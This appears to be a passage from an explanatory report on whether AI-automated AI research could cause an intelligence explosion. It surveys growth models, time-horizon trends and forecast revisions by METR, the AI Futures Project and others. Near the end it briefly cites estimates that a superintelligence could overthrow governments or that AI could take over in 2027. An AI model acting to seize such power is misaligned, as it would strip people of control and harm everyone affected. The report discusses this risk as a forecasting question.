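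Lambert accepts that AI will transform the engineering side of AI research. Much of this work has clear measures, such as training speed or the cost of each answer, so AI can keep improving it. Lambert expects AI to be superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years, and thinks it reasonable to expect AI to automate pretraining research, at least for the current kind of model, in two to three years. Lambert thinks industry researchers expect AI to surpass them soon because they see these gains every day. In Lambert's view, experiments will become much easier to run, but the models will not become "dramatically different in nature".

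In the March essay, Lambert called this "lossy self-improvement", because some of the benefit disappears each time AI helps to build its successor. One reason is that many copies of the same model tend to come up with the same ideas. People also run out of tasks to give them. A researcher can keep three or four agents busy, and some can get value out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem. Research leaders will also still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Lambert sees this as a small source of friction that better models will never remove.

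The more important claim for superintelligence is that AI will refine the current approach but not find the next one. Patel replies that methods developed for narrow purposes have often turned out to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and they first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems. But because people made those discoveries, they are good evidence that a new method can spread widely and weaker evidence that AI will find one. Neither Anthropic's faster pace nor AI's success on well-defined mathematical problems settles whether it will, so Lambert's doubt remains reasonable.

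Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that even if AI were fully autonomous and no research task needed people, the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In a simple version of such a loop, each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement a fifth or a tenth as large, so an initial gain of 10% would add up to only 11–12.5% in total before the effect died out. In a self-sustaining loop, each gain would be at least as large as the one before.

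According to Smith's summary, Naam thinks the loop is weak for four reasons. AI could automate only short pieces of research. Each increase in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the one before. Faster progress would take exponentially more money and computing power. And there was no sign yet that progress was accelerating. METR's report undermines the last reason, and METR also observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Naam replies that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders cannot check it.

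But a single doubling doesn't refute Naam's estimate. AI could double the pace of research and then add little more if each further improvement were much harder to find. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, find that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of progress costs more than the last. Naam's estimate would be much harder to defend if the pace of research doubled again without a large increase in computing power.

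Superintelligence could be near even if Naam is right about the self-improvement loop. He expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and companies can keep making AI more capable by spending more on it, whether or not each improvement speeds up the next. Smith, who published the essay and is agnostic about an intelligence explosion, expects AI to become strongly superhuman at most or all things soon even without one.

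## The case that progress can accelerate while some tasks still need people

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth can explode even if machines never do everything, as long as the share of tasks that need people shrinks fast enough. Across the American economy, that share has shrunk by only about 1.7% a year. Tadepalli applies nearly the same equations to AI research, where the share may be shrinking much faster. Researchers call it a software intelligence explosion when AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone, with fixed computing hardware and a fixed human staff. In Tadepalli's model, this can happen even though people always have some tasks left to do.

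### Two conditions for acceleration

Let *A* stand for the level of AI technology and *R* for research output, which people and AI produce together. Technology improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant, and λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling research doubles progress if λ is one, but brings a smaller gain if λ is lower, because some researchers repeat each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research output stays the same, a 1% rise in *A* lowers the growth rate of *A* by β%, so research output has to keep rising to keep growth steady.

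Better technology raises research output in two ways. It lets AI do more of the tasks, so fewer are left to people:

share that needs people = *A*^(−μ)

If μ (mu) were 0.5, a hundredfold improvement in technology would cut this share from 100% to 10%, and another hundredfold improvement would cut it to 1%, but the share never reaches zero. Better technology also lets the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can already do. This efficiency rises in proportion to *A*^η (eta).

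Tadepalli keeps the two effects separate because adding AI workers is different from improving them. In simpler growth models, enough weak researchers can equal a brilliant one. These models imply, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these numbers are above one:

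capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

efficiency returns = λη / β

Capability returns measure how many times the ceiling on research output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The ceiling is what the staff could achieve with unlimited AI labour. Efficiency returns measure how many times the actual supply of AI labour from the same chips doubles for each doubling of that effort.

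The next table shows why both have to be high. It gives research output, calculated from Tadepalli's equations with σ at 0.5, as a multiple of what the staff would produce without AI.

| Automated share | AI labour 100 times the staff | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55 | 93 | 99 |
| 99% | 101 | 926 | 5,050 |
| 99.9% | 101 | 1,001 | 9,921 |

Each row shows how a laboratory's output changes if AI gets cheaper to run but learns no new tasks. Baumol's cost disease limits the gain, because people can't do the remaining tasks any faster. In the top row, a hundred times as much AI labour doesn't quite double output.

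If AI learns new tasks but gets no cheaper, output moves down a column of the table. The company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks, and its output can't exceed what its people and AI could produce together, which is 101 in the first column. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run.

### How fast the share that needs people is shrinking

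Nobody outside the AI companies can observe this share directly. Anthropic has sorted its own research work into 378 categories and weighted them by staff time, but it has published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore infers it from METR's time horizons, counting every task longer than the horizon as work for people. Above a certain length, the share of working hours that belongs to tasks longer than *T* is assumed to follow a power law:

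share of work in tasks longer than *T* is proportional to *T*^(−*k*)

The tail index, *k*, is higher when very long tasks make up less of the work. Each doubling of AI's time horizon multiplies the work left to people by 2^(−*k*). Tadepalli estimates that *k* is 1.31, so each doubling leaves people with 40% of the work they had before it. If they started with half the work, they would have 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and about 3% after three.

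Time horizons doubled every 131 days between 2023 and 2025, which is a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. (On this scale, 0.69 means doubling every year.) Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, which can't contribute when hardware is fixed. Staff at the leading companies grew at a rate of 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year. With σ at 0.61, and allowing for rounding,

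capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) = 3.45

At that value, each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling about 11-fold, when twofold would be enough. The same formula shows how far the result depends on the inputs:

| Change from the baseline | Capability returns |
|---|---|
| None | 3.45 |
| Time horizons double every 196 days, as over 2019–2025 | 2.31 |
| Researchers can't move to the remaining tasks | 2.11 |
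| σ = 0.3, as in Jones and Tonetti | 1.92 |
| Tail index of 0.52 | 1.37 |
| σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.35 |
| σ = 0.3 and a tail index of 0.52 | 0.76 |
| σ = 0.3 and researchers can't move | 0.58 |

The most surprising result is in the Amdahl's law row. Progress still accelerates even if AI's extra work on some tasks can't make up for slow work on others, provided that AI keeps taking over the tasks that need people at this speed. But two pessimistic assumptions together are enough to reverse the result.

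The tail index is one of the weakest inputs. Tadepalli estimates it from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5. If the estimate includes every task longer than one hour, the index falls from 1.31 to 0.52. METR has 31 tasks that should take people eight hours or more, but it has measured human times for only five. AI research projects can last for months, so the power law is a guess for most of the work that matters.

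The capability condition might also eventually fail. This would happen if 1% of research, such as setting a laboratory's overall direction, stayed with people however long AI's time horizon became. With σ at 0.61, though, the ceiling would be about 134,000 times what people could do alone, so progress could speed up enormously before those tasks held it back.

Tadepalli's method treats a task's length as its difficulty, and it also relies on tasks that are tidier than most research. METR rates these tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, and the average task has about three of them. If AI learns tidy work much faster than messy work, the method will overstate how quickly the human share is falling.

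Anthropic's totals provide a rough check. The share of work that its AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, so the remaining share fell from 99% to 74%. That is a continuous rate of decline of about 0.7 a year, whereas Tadepalli's tail index and METR's trend together imply 2.5. Using 0.7 in the formula reduces capability returns to about 0.95, just below the threshold. Five months of data from one company are not conclusive, especially as AI was starting from almost nothing and "only high-level supervision" is a demanding standard. But they give some reason to think that tasks that still need people limit progress more than the baseline suggests.

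### Whether AI gets cheaper to run fast enough

Efficiency returns are a version of what other researchers call returns to research effort, meaning how many times the software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research input. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts from the point where AI has automated all AI research. No tasks need people at that point, so whether progress accelerates depends mainly on this number. If it is 3 and the first doubling of AI software efficiency takes a month, the next takes 19 days and the one after that takes 12. If it is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so progress slows.

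The estimates they collected from related fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems, with image recognition at 1.4. They also calculated a very rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general. Most of this evidence leaves out new abilities and improvements made after the main training run, either of which might double the number. Their best guess for AI is between 1 and 4.

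In the same year, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated returns of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research, though according to GovAI only one of their 90% ranges lies entirely above one. GovAI calculates that with returns in the middle of their estimates, and no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. Each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before, starting from 4.5 months.

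That calculation uses a λ of 1.4, which means doubling research effort more than doubles the pace of progress. Tadepalli rules this out, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were one and the returns stayed the same, the tenfold speedup would take nearly two years, so GovAI's date doesn't depend heavily on λ. It depends much more on whether returns are above one.

There are reasons to doubt that they are. Most estimates measure how much cheaper it has become to train AI, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much AI costs to use. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some improvements help only in larger training runs. If computing power stopped growing, fewer of those improvements would be useful. On the other hand, estimates based on training costs miss many improvements made after training.

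Tadepalli gives half the weight to a study of how far the price of running AI has fallen at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, efficiency grew at a rate of 1.17, or about 3.2-fold a year. Two estimates from training costs, for language models and image recognition, are somewhat lower, at 0.99 and 0.92. The last is far lower, at 0.09, because it counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. The weighted average is 0.92, so

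efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The answer would rise to 1.36 using the price study alone and fall to 0.1 using only the lowest estimate. If research input includes computing power for experiments as well as staff, its growth rises to 1.15 a year and efficiency returns fall to 0.8.

### The simulation, and what it leaves open

To allow for this uncertainty, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times, choosing each input at random from a plausible range.

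| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| AI takes over tasks fast enough but doesn't get cheaper fast enough | 37% |
| AI gets cheaper fast enough but doesn't take over tasks fast enough | 7% |
| Neither condition holds | 7% |

Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of runs, so in this model the supply of AI labour is more likely than the remaining human tasks to prevent an explosion. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges simply cover the published evidence. The evidence on task lengths is also too weak to treat the 80% as a finding about AI companies.

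An explosion in the model could also be very gradual. At the baseline, once efficiency is the limit, each further doubling of cumulative research speeds up progress by only about 5%. A tenfold speedup would take nearly 50 doublings and require AI to become more than a quadrillion times as efficient, which might well be impossible on fixed hardware.

Progress could also speed up greatly without an explosion. GovAI estimates that one leading company's computing power could run the equivalent of at least a few million top researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. The leading companies employ thousands. In Tadepalli's model, an AI that learned nearly all the remaining tasks could therefore raise research output several hundredfold before AI labour ran short, even if it never became cheaper to run. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments,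 and including it would reduce the gain, perhaps by a lot. Even so, superintelligence could arrive before the acceleration faded.

Eth and Davidson make a similar point about a "fizzle", their word for progress that slows down after full automation. If the first doubling took a month and returns were 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. They consider that roughly comparable to recent progress from software and hardware combined, and the improvement would start from AI that could already do all AI research.

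### Other breaks in the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take another approach and don't need to know what share of tasks AI can do. They consider how much a better AI model improves the next one. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers to find better algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating if

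returns to research effort × response of research to AI capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They put the returns at one and the response of capability to algorithms at about 6.5. The remaining number is how much one extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point ahead of Opus 4.7 on the index.

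Opus 4.8 is also 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as fast, though Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is too high. A fourfold speedup is equivalent to 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. Even if staff really did work four times as fast, algorithmic research would be only 2.15 times as fast under Redwood Research's formula, or about 5% per point.

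They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. An average over 16 points could easily hide a recent change. For example, if staff became only 1.2 times as fast over the first eight points and four times as fast by the end of the next eight, the later points would be worth 16% each. The threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. One estimate they cite is a tenfold annual gain, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. However, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing that much faster, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher.

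Besides people, the loop depends on data and on computing power for experiments, training and running AI researchers. If any of these inputs is scarce and hard to replace, a more capable AI adds less and less to research. A loop that is strong enough today might then produce only a temporary acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For instance, if a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. And if AI improves only one of two processes that training needs, the other soon takes up nearly all the computing power. Tadepalli's model can also produce a temporary acceleration, for instance if AI gets cheaper quickly but takes over the remaining tasks too slowly. But the model leaves out limits like the chip's capacity, because it assumes that each 1% improvement in technology always cuts the human share by one fixed percentage and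 the cost of AI labour by another.

The loop could also run mainly on narrow abilities. AI might keep getting better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the results, while improving slowly at work that is harder to judge. That would accelerate AI research but would not by itself produce superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. They add that it might become broad if, for example, AI discovered how to learn new skills from very little data.

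All of these calculations assume fixed hardware. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which research in one field helps research in others and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if software alone is not. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years.

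Their result holds despite bottlenecks as long as automation advances fast enough, and Tadepalli's capability condition depends on the same thing. But the six years begin with software research already fully automated, so they don't measure how long tasks that need people will delay that point. GovAI notes that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how strongly they would hold back progress. The wider loops are also slower, because companies need years to build chip factories and data centres.

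### How long each round takes

In Tadepalli's equations, accelerating progress always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality, AI improves in rounds, because each system has to be built before it can help build the next one. Suppose the first round takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into four years. But if every round took at least a month, there could be at most 12 a year, and progress could not reach infinity at a finite date, no matter how much AI improved in each round.

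Progress could still accelerate for a long while. Ord thinks it plausible that growth will speed up as AI takes over more tasks and rounds get shorter, then settle at a fast but steady rate when they can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Measurements over a few months can't show which path AI is on, because whether progress runs away depends on how the loop behaves at levels of ability that no AI has reached. This problem affects every estimate of returns discussed earlier, including those well above one.

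People's tasks can also limit progress by setting a minimum length for each round, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. In that model the staff can divide their time among the remaining tasks however they like, so a task that shrinks to a tiny share of the work stops mattering. But if every round includes a decision that takes people a week, no round can be shorter than a week, even if the decision is a thousandth of the work. For now this would hardly matter, since the largest training runs can take three months or more. It would start to matter once AI had shortened everything else, but even then there could be 52 rounds a year. Progress can be very fast without continuing to accelerate. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into each year.

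## The case for superintelligence within a few years, and how its dates are computed

Even if AI progress can accelerate, forecasters can't predict when superintelligence will arrive without estimating how much of AI research AI can already do, how quickly that share is growing, and how much each increase speeds up the rest of the research. One of the most detailed attempts is the AI Futures Model, a simulation that the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. It runs the same equations many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, some taken from data and the rest guessed.

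### From coding to research output

The model measures an AI's ability by its effective compute, which is the computing power a company would need to train an equally capable AI with today's methods. Effective compute equals the computing power used for training multiplied by software efficiency, so a company can raise it with more chips or better algorithms.

As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The original version used METR's time horizons to work out when AI would reach the top of this curve. The forecasters guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would need, then extended the trend to find the effective compute at which AI would reach it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who usually has the shortest timelines in the group, at first required a horizon of three years at an 80% success rate.

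Until AI reaches that point, people have to do the remaining coding tasks. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between coding tasks at about one third. Under the ceiling formula given earlier, a company whose AI can do 99% of coding tasks could get at most 1,000 times as much coding done, even with unlimited AI labour. Extra coders are worth less than faster ones, so the model takes roughly the square root of this gain, which is equivalent to making each coder about 32 times as fast.

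The model then combines coding with computing power for experiments, using an elasticity of about 0.87. If the two had equal weight and computing power stayed the same, coding 32 times as fast would make experimental work only about 4.5 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would speed up experimental work by a limited factor, for which the forecasters' 90% range is 2 to about 200.

Research output also depends on research taste, which in the model means the value a researcher gets from each experiment. A one-in-a-thousand researcher gets 3.7 times as much as the median one. AI replaces the researchers it can outdo, starting with the weakest, so the company's average rises slowly at first. Once AI matches the best researchers, the average experiment is worth about 3.4 times as much as under human researchers, and research output in the same example would be about 15 times the human level.

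The last step converts research into better software:

growth rate of software efficiency = research output / *S*^β

Here *S* is software efficiency, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the central case β is 0.315, so each time software efficiency doubles, the company needs 24% more research output to keep improving it at the same pace. Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI do more coding tasks and improves its taste, and the cycle repeats.

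### Before and after people stop coding

This feedback is fairly weak while people still do some of the coding. The forecasters overestimated it in an earlier model, published with AI 2027. With its central inputs, that model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat harder than the Automated Coder. The new model gave December 2031.

About two of the five extra years came from lowering the estimated gains from partial automation. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, with no allowance for diminishing returns. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help before full automation. Another year came from including computing power for experiments, which was missing from the old model, and another from slower expected growth in hardware and staff. New estimates of other inputs, mainly the time horizon trend, added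 the last year.

Between the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher, people still choose experiments and interpret the results. After that, the model includes no tasks that require people, and continued acceleration depends mostly on research taste. In the central case, each doubling of effective compute improves AI's taste by about 19%, less than the 24% needed to keep doublings of research speed from slowing down. With better taste alone, each doubling would take about 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster instead. Even when they don't, growth in computing power can still lead to superintelligence.

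With inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, the model gave a 26% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. The August 2026 version made very fast takeoffs less likely because, in the model, a company now has to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms. Their colleague Brendan Halstead gave a one-in-four chance that unknown steps that must happen in order would extend the time from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI to at least six months.

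The model's weakest step is converting skill at AI research into skill at everything else, which the AI Futures Project itself calls very rough. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines usually doubt this step in particular, because of obstacles such as the need for data from other fields.

### Why one input can move the date by two decades

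The predicted date of the Automated Coder depends heavily on whether each doubling of AI's time horizon takes less time than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this one input can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose AI's time horizon is eight hours and the next doubling takes four months. The table shows how long AI would take to reach a horizon of one working month or 100 working years. Kokotajlo has mentioned both as possible requirements for an Automated Coder.

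| Time each doubling takes | One working month | 100 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | 15 months | 31 months |
| Always four months | 18 months | 58 months |
| 10% more than the last | 21 months | 121 months |

The shape of the trend hardly matters if a one-month horizon is enough, but if AI needs a horizon of 100 years, the wait is either under three years or about ten, depending on the shape.

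The forecasters expect the doublings to speed up because, if AI eventually beats people at coding tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite, and a trend that doubles at fixed intervals never reaches infinity. But this reasoning doesn't establish when the speedup will happen. In December 2025, assuming a fixed doubling time instead moved Kokotajlo's date from 2029 to 2034. Shortening that doubling time to about four months, as seen in recent models, moved the date back to 2030.

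The trend may also describe real research badly, as Naam's comparison with task lengths measured inside OpenAI and Google suggests.

### A simpler model with no full automation

METR's own model avoids time horizons and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It makes three deliberately conservative assumptions: AI never takes over every research task, more work on one task can't make up for less on another, and the time horizon trend doesn't bend upward. The model also doesn't require AI to have superhuman research taste, because it doesn't treat taste as a separate skill.

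In this model, the automated share *a* depends on effective compute, *E*:

*a* / (1 − *a*) = (*E* / *H*)^*v*

*H* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks, and *v* measures how readily better AI takes over more of them. Staff move to the remaining tasks, as in the earlier ceiling formula. With *L* for human staff and *C* for computing power, research output is

(*L* / (1 − *a*))^α × *C*^ζ

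where α and ζ (zeta) say how much each input contributes.

A hand calculation using the middle of METR's ranges gives an approximate date for 99% automation. In January 2026 AI could do about 37.5% of research tasks, so the ratio of automated to remaining tasks was 0.6. At 99% automation the ratio is 99, which is 165 times as high. With *v* at about 0.35, effective compute has to grow roughly two-million-fold to raise the ratio that much. It was growing about 13-fold a year, the product of a fivefold gain in software and a 2.6-fold gain in hardware. At that rate AI reaches 99% after 5.7 years, in September 2031.

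The full simulation gives a median date of late 2032. In it, research speeds up as AI takes over more tasks, but software also becomes harder to improve, and hardware and staff grow more slowly from about 2029. The most important inputs are *v* and the rate at which ideas get harder to find. In the hand calculation, varying *v* alone across METR's range gives dates from about the start of 2029 to mid-2034.

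Tasks that still need people delay superintelligence only slightly in this forecast, because METR gives labour a small weight. If that weight, α, is 0.2, raising the automated share from 50% to 99% gives each remaining task 50 times as much human effort but multiplies research output by only 2.2. Growth in computing power contributes more, so the forecast depends on companies continuing to buy much more hardware for several years and doesn't require a strong feedback loop.

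Most of METR's simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times the original research output by 2035. METR suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from inputs that METR describes as educated guesses, and the model is hard to test against the past because AI did very little AI research before 2025. The model also doesn't predict how long it would take to get from 99% automation to superintelligence.

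### How the forecasts moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that 2027 had been the forecasters' single most likely year for superintelligence. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving, were later. Several newspapers nevertheless reported the December model as a retreat from a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. The next table shows how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians changed. These medians include their own adjustments to the model's results.

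| Forecast made | Full coding automation, Kokotajlo | Full coding automation, Lifland | Later milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, with AI 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | AI that matches top experts at nearly everything: 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland) |
| January 2026, after the new model | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | The same milestone: December 2030 (Kokotajlo), January 2035 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About 1.5 years sooner than in January |
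| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Probably by the end of 2027 | Probably by the end of 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher: probably in 2027. Top-Expert-Dominating AI: 35–65% before 2028 |

The coding column for April 2025 refers to the superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone. The coding dates for November 2026 follow from the definitions, since a Superhuman AI Researcher must also be able to do all the coding.

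In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. METR's new set of tasks showed a steeper trend, and recent models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

In August Lifland and colleagues began to rely more on coding uplift, which is labour uplift for programmers alone. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they extrapolated the excess above 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If uplift had been only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that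 probably underestimated it, the same trend would take a year longer to reach 20.

Kokotajlo's estimates gave similar dates whether the model used uplift, time horizons or AI companies' revenue. The forecasters found this encouraging but conceded that they might have subconsciously chosen inputs that favored their existing views.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared events with their own scenario, AI 2027. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this estimate to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

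Within ten months, Lifland's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything moved from 2035 to around the end of 2027. The forecasters deserve credit for revising openly when evidence comes in, but a date that has moved this far in a year could easily move again.

### The November 2026 update

The latest revision is mainly due to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, which Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic. They used several methods to work out what that speedup implied for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

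| Method | Date it gives |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The labour uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research work at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Each gain in AI's general ability speeds up research by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
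| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The methods based on research taste, labour uplift and Anthropic's own work extend recent trends without assuming that further automation will speed them up, so the dates they give could be too late. But staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the labour uplift method's dates too early.

For the last row, the forecasters kept only the simulations in which the AI speedup in November 2026 was close to 1.7. In these runs, AI usually had better research taste than they had assumed, and in the median run its taste already matched a median researcher's in September. The runs also include the effect of further automation, so they reach the Superhuman AI Researcher sooner than the simple trends do. When the forecasters also required a speedup of about 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because a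 rise from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November is slower than the rise in most of the runs that matched November alone.

Filtering works well if the model is right and only its inputs were uncertain. But even in Kokotajlo's version, a speedup of at least 1.7 by then had less than a 4% chance. That might mean the unlikely runs were the accurate ones. It might also mean the equations are wrong, in which case the surviving runs may be no more reliable than the rest. February 2027 is best read as what the model implies if its structure is sound.

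The agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on data from one company or on METR's assessment of it. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Tadepalli adds that extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of the speedup. If so, AI's contribution is smaller, and the dates in the table are too early.

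In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

Since August, the AI Futures forecasts have also described what would happen if companies went as fast as technically possible. The forecasters do not want this outcome, and on 1 December Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) called for a pause in AI research as soon as possible.

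### Other forecasts, and what they count as superintelligence

Patel expected in November 2026 that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. That level of ability is close to the definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, so it's less demanding than superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it. Earlier that year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

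Patel changed position after watching AI solve well-defined mathematical problems. Mathematicians value proofs largely because proofs lead to new concepts, which AI has shown little sign of finding. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, which they can test. Patel therefore thinks that persistence and a talent for connecting existing ideas will achieve more in AI research than in mathematics. For example, researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, according to an argument Patel credits to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, because some of its main ideas were already known.

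Kokotajlo similarly thinks that the abilities today's AI most plausibly lacks are continuing to learn on the job and learning from little data. AI may not need either ability to automate most AI research, and the automated research could then develop both. This works only if the research tasks still left to people don't depend on those same abilities.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks superintelligence could come even sooner. In an interview (Patel, 2026), he gives a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. He argues that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with. If so, slow data collection in the outside world might not delay a dangerous system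 much, even if it delayed one that could do every job. Christiano separately puts the chance that AI actually takes over in 2027 at about 10% (Constantin, 2026).

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that the difference between their probabilities is not huge, and that either is high enough to warrant a serious plan.

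Broader surveys are older and give a wider spread of dates. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median of 2047 for when machines could outperform people at every possible task without help, and 2116 for when all human occupations could be fully automated. An AI that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many of them had not thought the question through. Their answers also changed a lot depending on whether the survey gave them a year and asked for the probability, or gave them a probability and asked for the year. In December 2025, an aggregate of questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030.

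These groups' recent record gives some reason to lean toward the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took between six and 18. But these forecasts covered abilities that AI gained while people were still doing much of the research, so this record is weaker evidence of how quickly AI could go on to superintelligence without human researchers.

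## Which AI research tasks still need people

Forecasts of automated AI research depend on how much of the work still needs people. Until recently, even the AI companies had little direct evidence on this. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative. Much better evidence came in September, when Anthropic and OpenAI both published measurements of how their researchers use AI.

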